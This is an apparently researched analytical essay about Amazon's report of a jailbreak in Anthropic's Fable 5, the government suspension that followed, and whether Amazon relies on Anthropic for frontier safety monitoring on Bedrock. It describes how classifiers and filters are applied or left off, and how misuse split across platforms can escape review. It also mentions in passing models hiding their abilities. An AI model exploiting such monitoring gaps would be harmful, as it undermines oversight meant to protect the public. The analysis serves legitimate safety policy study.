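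Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and also thought the danger was small. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so she is not fully independent, and Amazon does not seem to have published the report. Still, nobody has made public any evidence that the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos special. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this.

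Part of the disagreement may be about what to compare the model with. Anthropic compared Fable with other AI models and concluded that the jailbreak added almost nothing. When Amazon studied whether one of its own models could help people plan CBRN attacks, it compared the model with a search engine. A researcher who applied that standard to Fable could reasonably have found the same result worrying.

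Amazon probably told Anthropic before Jassy spoke to officials. Herrera and Nolan write that it "promptly notified Anthropic" before then, and nothing Anthropic has published contradicts this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, says the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the cause, but does not mention who had supplied the report or when.

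Amazon can't have told Anthropic much before it told the government, though. Fable came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, so Anthropic had at most two days to examine the finding and respond. Security researchers often give a software company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Amazon told the government rather than the public, which is much less risky, and an urgent danger can justify a shorter wait. But if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic's tests suggest, there was time to let Anthropic investigate.

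Each side's public account was incomplete. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask leading cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had already argued, on the day of the order, that it should not have to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow weakness. It wrote that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

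### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations but helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

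In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a better version of its classifier, the smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the new version stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts more harmless programming work than the previous version did. Anthropic made this change because of something Amazon found, though it still considered the finding minor. It might have done the same if Amazon had reported the weakness and waited, but it is very unlikely that it would have taken the model away from every user.

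Anthropic also began to write a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

The draft counts weaker AI models as existing tools, so Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first point. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. If it does, Amazon will have helped write one of Anthropic's safety procedures, which could matter more in the long run than three weeks of lost access to Fable.

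Most critics blamed the government. In Nashville Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from their own research. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought it was on "very shaky legal ground". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that labs might become less open with officials. Politicians in Britain and France took the shutdown as proof that their countries relied too heavily on American AI.

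A source familiar with the government's thinking defended the order, telling Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided it by pausing access while it fixed the problem. Criticism of Amazon was milder and came partly from inside the company. One engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched".

### Partner, host or rival?

Amazon had tested Anthropic's models as a Glasswing partner, apparently reported the problem to Anthropic, and later helped assess the fix. These facts suggest that it was simply checking the work of a company it had invested in, but its researchers could have done all this without the investment. Anyone could test Fable, and Anthropic soon opened a programme for outside researchers who found jailbreaks. An investor worried about its money would also have had good reason to keep the matter private, because Anthropic had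 confidentially filed to go public. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* called it unusual, "to put it mildly", for a major investor to report its own holding to the government.

Amazon said it spoke as a cloud provider. AWS hosts other companies' data and software, so a model that helped criminals break into computers would threaten both Amazon and its customers. This would explain why Jassy brought up the hacking abilities of every frontier model, and why at least five other companies called officials at about the same time. It also fits with Amazon's leaders usually describing AI risk as a security problem. The main problem with this explanation is that AWS was itself selling Fable. If Amazon thought the model was dangerous, it could have suspended it on Bedrock while Anthropic investigated, but none of the main accounts of that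 week mentions Amazon doing so.

The suspicion that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor rests mostly on motive, and nobody has published a document or named a witness to support it. Amazon builds its own models and has invested in OpenAI, which stood to gain customers while Fable was offline. Jassy must also have known that the administration was already fighting with Anthropic, so he could have guessed that a warning might lead to drastic action. But Amazon's Nova models were too weak to replace Fable, and Amazon had much more to lose than to gain. The order endangered Anthropic's IPO, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth many times its original investment. The Miami Herald reported that a spokesperson confirmed the cutoff also affected AWS.

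The evidence best fits a cloud company that was worried about hacking, could get the government to listen and perhaps did not expect such a harsh response. Herrera and Nolan could not establish what Jassy thought would happen. Whatever he intended, Amazon's influence that week came from its reputation for security and its access to senior officials. A company with both could have done the same without owning any of Anthropic. Once the government had the report, Amazon could not control what happened next.

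## Does Amazon leave frontier safety to Anthropic?

Amazon leaves much of the research on frontier risks, and most of the public argument about them, to Anthropic and other developers. It tests its own models with help from outside specialists and checks how customers use Claude on Bedrock. But AWS staff review what customers write only when a model's developer requires it, so the safety of the models Amazon sells depends heavily on how careful each developer is.

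A web search found no named critic who accuses Amazon of outsourcing frontier safety to Anthropic. Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, made a related criticism of Amazon's first investment in Anthropic in 2023. She expected Anthropic to struggle to avoid Amazon's influence, and thought the deal showed "that productization has taken over". If she is right and Amazon does outsource frontier safety, it is giving Anthropic commercial reasons to be less careful while relying on it for safety.

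### Four jobs a company could hand over

A company outsources frontier safety when it relies on someone else for safety work it would otherwise have to do itself. That work includes at least four jobs: studying how AI could become dangerous and how to control it, testing particular models, arguing publicly about the risks, and taking responsibility for harm. A company can outsource one of these jobs and keep the others.

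| Job | For Amazon's own models | For Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Amazon, partly through grants to universities | Mostly Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Testing | Amazon, with METR and Nemesys Insights | Mostly the developers and their outside testers; Amazon has tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards |
| Public argument about risk | Amazon, seldom and briefly | Anthropic and OpenAI |
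| Answering for harm | Amazon covers some copyright claims; customers are responsible for what they do with a model | Anthropic covers similar claims over Claude; customers are again responsible for what they do |

No published evaluation of Nova lists Anthropic as a tester, so Amazon doesn't seem to leave the safety of its own models to Anthropic. The charge is plausible only for the models that Amazon sells on behalf of other companies. For those, Amazon would be relying on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, because OpenAI does the same jobs for its own models.

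### The argument for the charge

The argument has four premises:

1. The most capable models that Amazon sells are not its own.
2. Amazon's framework does not cover those models.
3. Amazon relies on their developers' safety policies instead.
4. Amazon's own safety effort is small by comparison.

Amazon's benchmark results show that the best Claude and GPT models are well ahead of Ergo, and the framework covers only models "developed by Amazon", so the first two premises are true. The gap in coverage could soon matter more for hacking. クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026) reports that Matt Garman announced in December that Bedrock would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Its name suggests that it is meant for security work, and Amazon's threshold for offensive cyber operations will not apply to it.

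Amazon's other safety documents also focus on its own models. In its report to the OECD, Amazon called itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" but wrote mainly about Nova. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* acknowledges that other companies' models may power AWS's services, but its only example of testing for severe risks involves Nova Premier.

Amazon relies on developers' policies but adds its own rules and checks. It is harder to establish whether Amazon's research effort is small compared with Anthropic's, because neither company publishes the necessary figures.

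All four premises could also be true of a responsible company. A pharmacy sells medicines it did not invent, relies on the manufacturers' trials and does very little research compared with them, but nobody accuses it of neglecting drug safety. The charge against Amazon holds only if its reliance on other companies leaves important work undone.

### Amazon's own safety research

In the framework, Amazon lists several ways it supports AI safety research. It gives grants through the Amazon Research Awards and funds university centres, including one for secure and trusted machine learning at the University of Southern California and a science hub at MIT. It also runs the Trusted AI Challenge, a competition in which university teams try to make AI coding assistants safer or to break other teams' defences. Amazon says it also publishes its own findings at safety conferences.

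The framework also names the AGI SF Lab, which Amazon has since closed, as a place where the company accelerates its safety work. Amazon has not said publicly where that work went, if it continued. It may have continued, since the researchers could have moved to Pieter Abbeel's group or to one of Amazon's responsible AI teams.

Amazon's most useful published work on severe risk comes from testing its own models. Its CBRN study with Nemesys gave other developers numerical criteria for uplift, and it made a serious attempt to measure misbehaviour by Nova agents in simulated research projects. Amazon also funded other researchers' work through a donation to an international alignment project.

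Anthropic has organised more of its company around frontier safety than Amazon has. It describes a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science Team, each with its own research blog, and a Safeguards team that works with outside experts to test whether its models follow its usage policy. METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested Anthropic models. Amazon's Responsible AI Governance team checks compliance with company rules, which is different from researching how models could become dangerous.

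A fair comparison would need staff numbers or budgets, and Amazon gives neither in the framework's list of research programmes. Anthropic wrote that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the model's release, by moving people from other teams, but it did not say how many there were. Counting papers on responsible AI would not give a fair comparison either, because many of Amazon's are about fairness and privacy, which have little to do with a model that deceives its developers.

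Anthropic very probably does more misalignment research than Amazon, since it has a team dedicated to the subject and trains far more capable models. But Anthropic is an unusually demanding standard, and the comparison leaves out Amazon's main strength, which is security. Preventing theft of a dangerous model's weights is safety work too, even if most of the people who do it at Amazon are ordinary security engineers. Anthropic described the partnership in roughly these terms from the start. *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* said that Anthropic would bring "frontier safety research and products" and AWS would bring its skill at running secure infrastructure.

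### What Amazon does as a host

AWS runs each developer's models on Bedrock in separate accounts that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon is therefore responsible for guarding copies of some of the most capable models in the world. It is now taking on the same job in customers' own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that customers could run Claude there on equipment that AWS operates. AWS had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could offer this.

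Bedrock customers have to follow both AWS's rules and the model developer's. AWS may use automated systems to look for violations of either. If they find a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't answer or who breaks the rules.

How closely AWS watches depends on the model. The table combines the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention*.

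| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS staff may review them |
| OpenAI's closed models | Only what an automated classifier flags, for up to 30 days | None mentioned; automated checks |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models (open-weight) | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's closed models | None mentioned |
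| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None |

These rules usually apply, but some customers can get exemptions. AWS also checks separately for images of child sexual abuse and may report them to the authorities.

Anthropic set the strict rules for Fable. It calls its most capable models Covered Models and keeps their traffic for at least 30 days by default, because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies these rules wherever the models are sold, including Bedrock.

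When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers who wanted to use it on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic for possible human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes the objections. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that customers had chosen Bedrock because it was "the neutral place between companies and model providers". One German user called the requirement a deal breaker, and another user worried about sending patients' data to a company that had no health privacy agreement with their organisation.

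By September, AWS's own staff had taken over the review, and the prompts and answers now stay with AWS. Amazon is therefore doing substantial safety work for Claude that it could have left to Anthropic, which is the best evidence against the charge. But the best evidence for the charge is in the same AWS documentation: "AWS reviews content only for models whose provider requires human review." Amazon has the staff and systems to monitor a dangerous model closely, but it lets each model's developer decide whether that model needs monitoring.

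Bedrock also offers Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can place around any model. AWS recommended using them when it began hosting the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a managed service in March 2025 (Ramel, 2025, *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails*). The filters can block offensive language and explicit content and remove personal data, which helps an honest company avoid embarrassment and privacy leaks. They do little to stop a customer who wants help with an attack, because that customer can leave them off.

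Amazon does test at least some other companies' models. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. She also wrote that AWS considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models, which is a broader duty than the framework accepts. But her post accompanied Fable's return after the June shutdown, and Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak after the model went on sale. In its published terms for Bedrock, AWS does not promise to test another company's model for severe risks before listing it. AWS may do so privately, and it would be surprising if nobody had tested a model as powerful as Fable.

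### Who answers for harm

In its service terms, AWS classifies every other company's model on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content". Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude there, although AWS sends the bill. AWS is the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models, but its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* still treats them as third-party content.

The main difference is who covers intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer because a Nova model's answer infringed a copyright, AWS will defend the customer and pay any damages, subject to some conditions. Anthropic makes a similar promise for Claude. Neither promise covers a cyber attack or a weapon. For both Nova and Claude, AWS tells customers that they are responsible for what they put into Bedrock and produce with it, so Amazon accepts little contractual responsibility for catastrophic misuse, even of its own models.

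In most cases, Anthropic's terms also limit what it and a customer can claim from each other to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If a customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic over it, the customer has to defend Anthropic. These contracts divide costs between the companies that sign them, but don't determine what the victims of an attack could claim in court from the attacker, Anthropic or Amazon.

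### Good reasons to leave work to developers

Developers are usually best placed to test their own models. Anthropic can examine Claude throughout training, compare versions with and without safeguards, and change the model if it finds a problem. AWS receives a finished model. Amazon would have little reason to repeat all of Anthropic's tests with less information, and doing so would mean more people handled the dangerous answers the tests produce.

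However, developers miss things, and they have a commercial interest in passing their own models. Pharmacies can rely on drug companies' trials because a regulator also examines the results. Frontier AI has much weaker outside checks, though Anthropic reports that US government researchers tested Fable's safeguards and found them very strong. Amazon's jailbreak, however minor, exposed a gap that Anthropic's testers had left open. A host can add a useful check by attacking the safeguards its customers will face, which takes far less work than a full evaluation.

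Another defence is that a company behind the frontier needs less frontier research. This was fair for a model as weak as Nova 2 Lite, but it is less convincing now that Amazon has released Ergo, which no partner's policy covers. Safety expertise also takes time to build. Anthropic could double its safeguards staff in a month because it already had suitable people in other teams. If Abbeel's group suddenly produced a much more dangerous model, Amazon could move security engineers just as quickly, but it might not have enough people who know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

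Amazon also has a reason to study other companies' models, because it depends on them. A bank that uses a Claude agent on AWS is exposed to any hidden flaw in Claude, however good Amazon's own models are.

Duplicated effort can also waste money. If every cloud company that hosts a model repeated a study as large as Amazon's on CBRN weapons, they would learn little from it. A second check is still useful if it catches flaws the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's tests miss one dangerous flaw in five and Amazon's quicker tests miss one in two. If their mistakes were independent, only one flaw in ten would get past both. The benefit would shrink if both companies used the same methods, which is a reason for Amazon's red team to try something new rather than do nothing.

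### The gap between host and developer

Because the two companies split the work, both can miss misuse that spans their platforms. Suppose a criminal group uses Claude on Bedrock to study the software that a hospital runs, and uses Claude on Anthropic's own platform to write tools for breaking into it. AWS can review the first set of conversations and Anthropic the second. Each set might look like ordinary security work, but anyone who saw both would be alarmed.

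There are some protections against this. Anthropic says its usage policy and real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, so the classifiers could block the most dangerous requests on either platform. AWS's service terms let AWS tell a model's developer how a customer is using the model, as long as AWS doesn't share the content. Amazon also says in the framework that it plans to share signs of threats with other developers through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly AWS passes on warnings about Bedrock customers.

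The gap also exists partly because customers pay for a service in which the developer can't read their data. The June arrangement failed to satisfy many of them because it gave Anthropic access. Customers who don't mind that can use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service in which Anthropic processes the data itself, outside AWS. Anthropic can spot misuse more easily there, but customers give up the privacy that made Bedrock attractive.

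A new programme will move some monitoring for misuse to customers. AWS and Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for companies that can't let anyone else hold their data, and The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Customers will be able to use their own cloud storage for the records needed to detect misuse. When an automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This should work well if a bank's employee misuses Claude or a hacker takes over the bank's account, but it would work badly if the customer was planning the attack, so much depends on which customers AWS and Anthropic admit to the programme.

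Until the end of 2026, eligible customers can use the covered Fable models on Bedrock without AWS keeping any of their prompts. This concession weakens monitoring across multiple requests, which Anthropic introduced because a single request can look harmless.

### An investor that profits from release

If Amazon refused to list a new Claude model on safety grounds, it could lose sales and damage its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic also profits from the release. Amazon therefore shares some of Anthropic's financial interests when it gives a second opinion by accepting Anthropic's judgment that a model is safe.

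The opinion may still be honest, and Amazon put its own investment at risk when it reported to the government in June 2026. But a published rule requiring AWS's security staff to approve every highly capable model before Bedrock lists it would be more reassuring than one dramatic warning, especially if those staff did not answer to the people responsible for sales.

### Division of labour or free riding?

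Free riding can look much the same from outside as a sensible division of labour. A free rider benefits from work that others pay for and contributes less than its fair share. In a sensible division of labour, companies also rely on each other's work, but they have agreed who does what and somebody checks for gaps.

The most revealing evidence would be how Amazon treats a model whose developer asks for very little monitoring. AWS monitors Fable closely because Anthropic insists on it. Amazon would clearly be making its own judgment about danger if AWS applied the same monitoring to an equally capable model from a careless developer. If AWS sold that model with only optional filters, the charge of free riding would be hard to answer. Amazon's current rule on human review suggests that AWS would require only the optional filters, although the models it monitors lightly have mostly been weaker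 than Fable and may not have needed more.

It would also help if Amazon published how many times it has refused or delayed another company's model because of a severe risk, which it could do without naming the developers. Zero cases over several years would suggest that its review, if it has one, is a formality, unless Amazon could show that it raised problems and developers fixed them before launch.

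Three figures would help test the claim that Amazon contributes little to frontier safety research: how many people work mainly on severe risks, how much computing power they get, and how much Amazon spends on tests that other companies can use. Amazon doesn't need to match Anthropic, because it trains weaker models. But its spending should reflect what it earns from selling frontier models as well as how dangerous its own models are.

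Finally, developers change their policies, and Anthropic has already weakened its pledge to pause if it approaches its own red lines. A host that had deliberately divided safety work with Anthropic would have asked what replaced the pledge and decided whether its own checks should be stricter. Amazon's records of any such discussion would show whether it had chosen to rely on Anthropic's policy or had never examined it.
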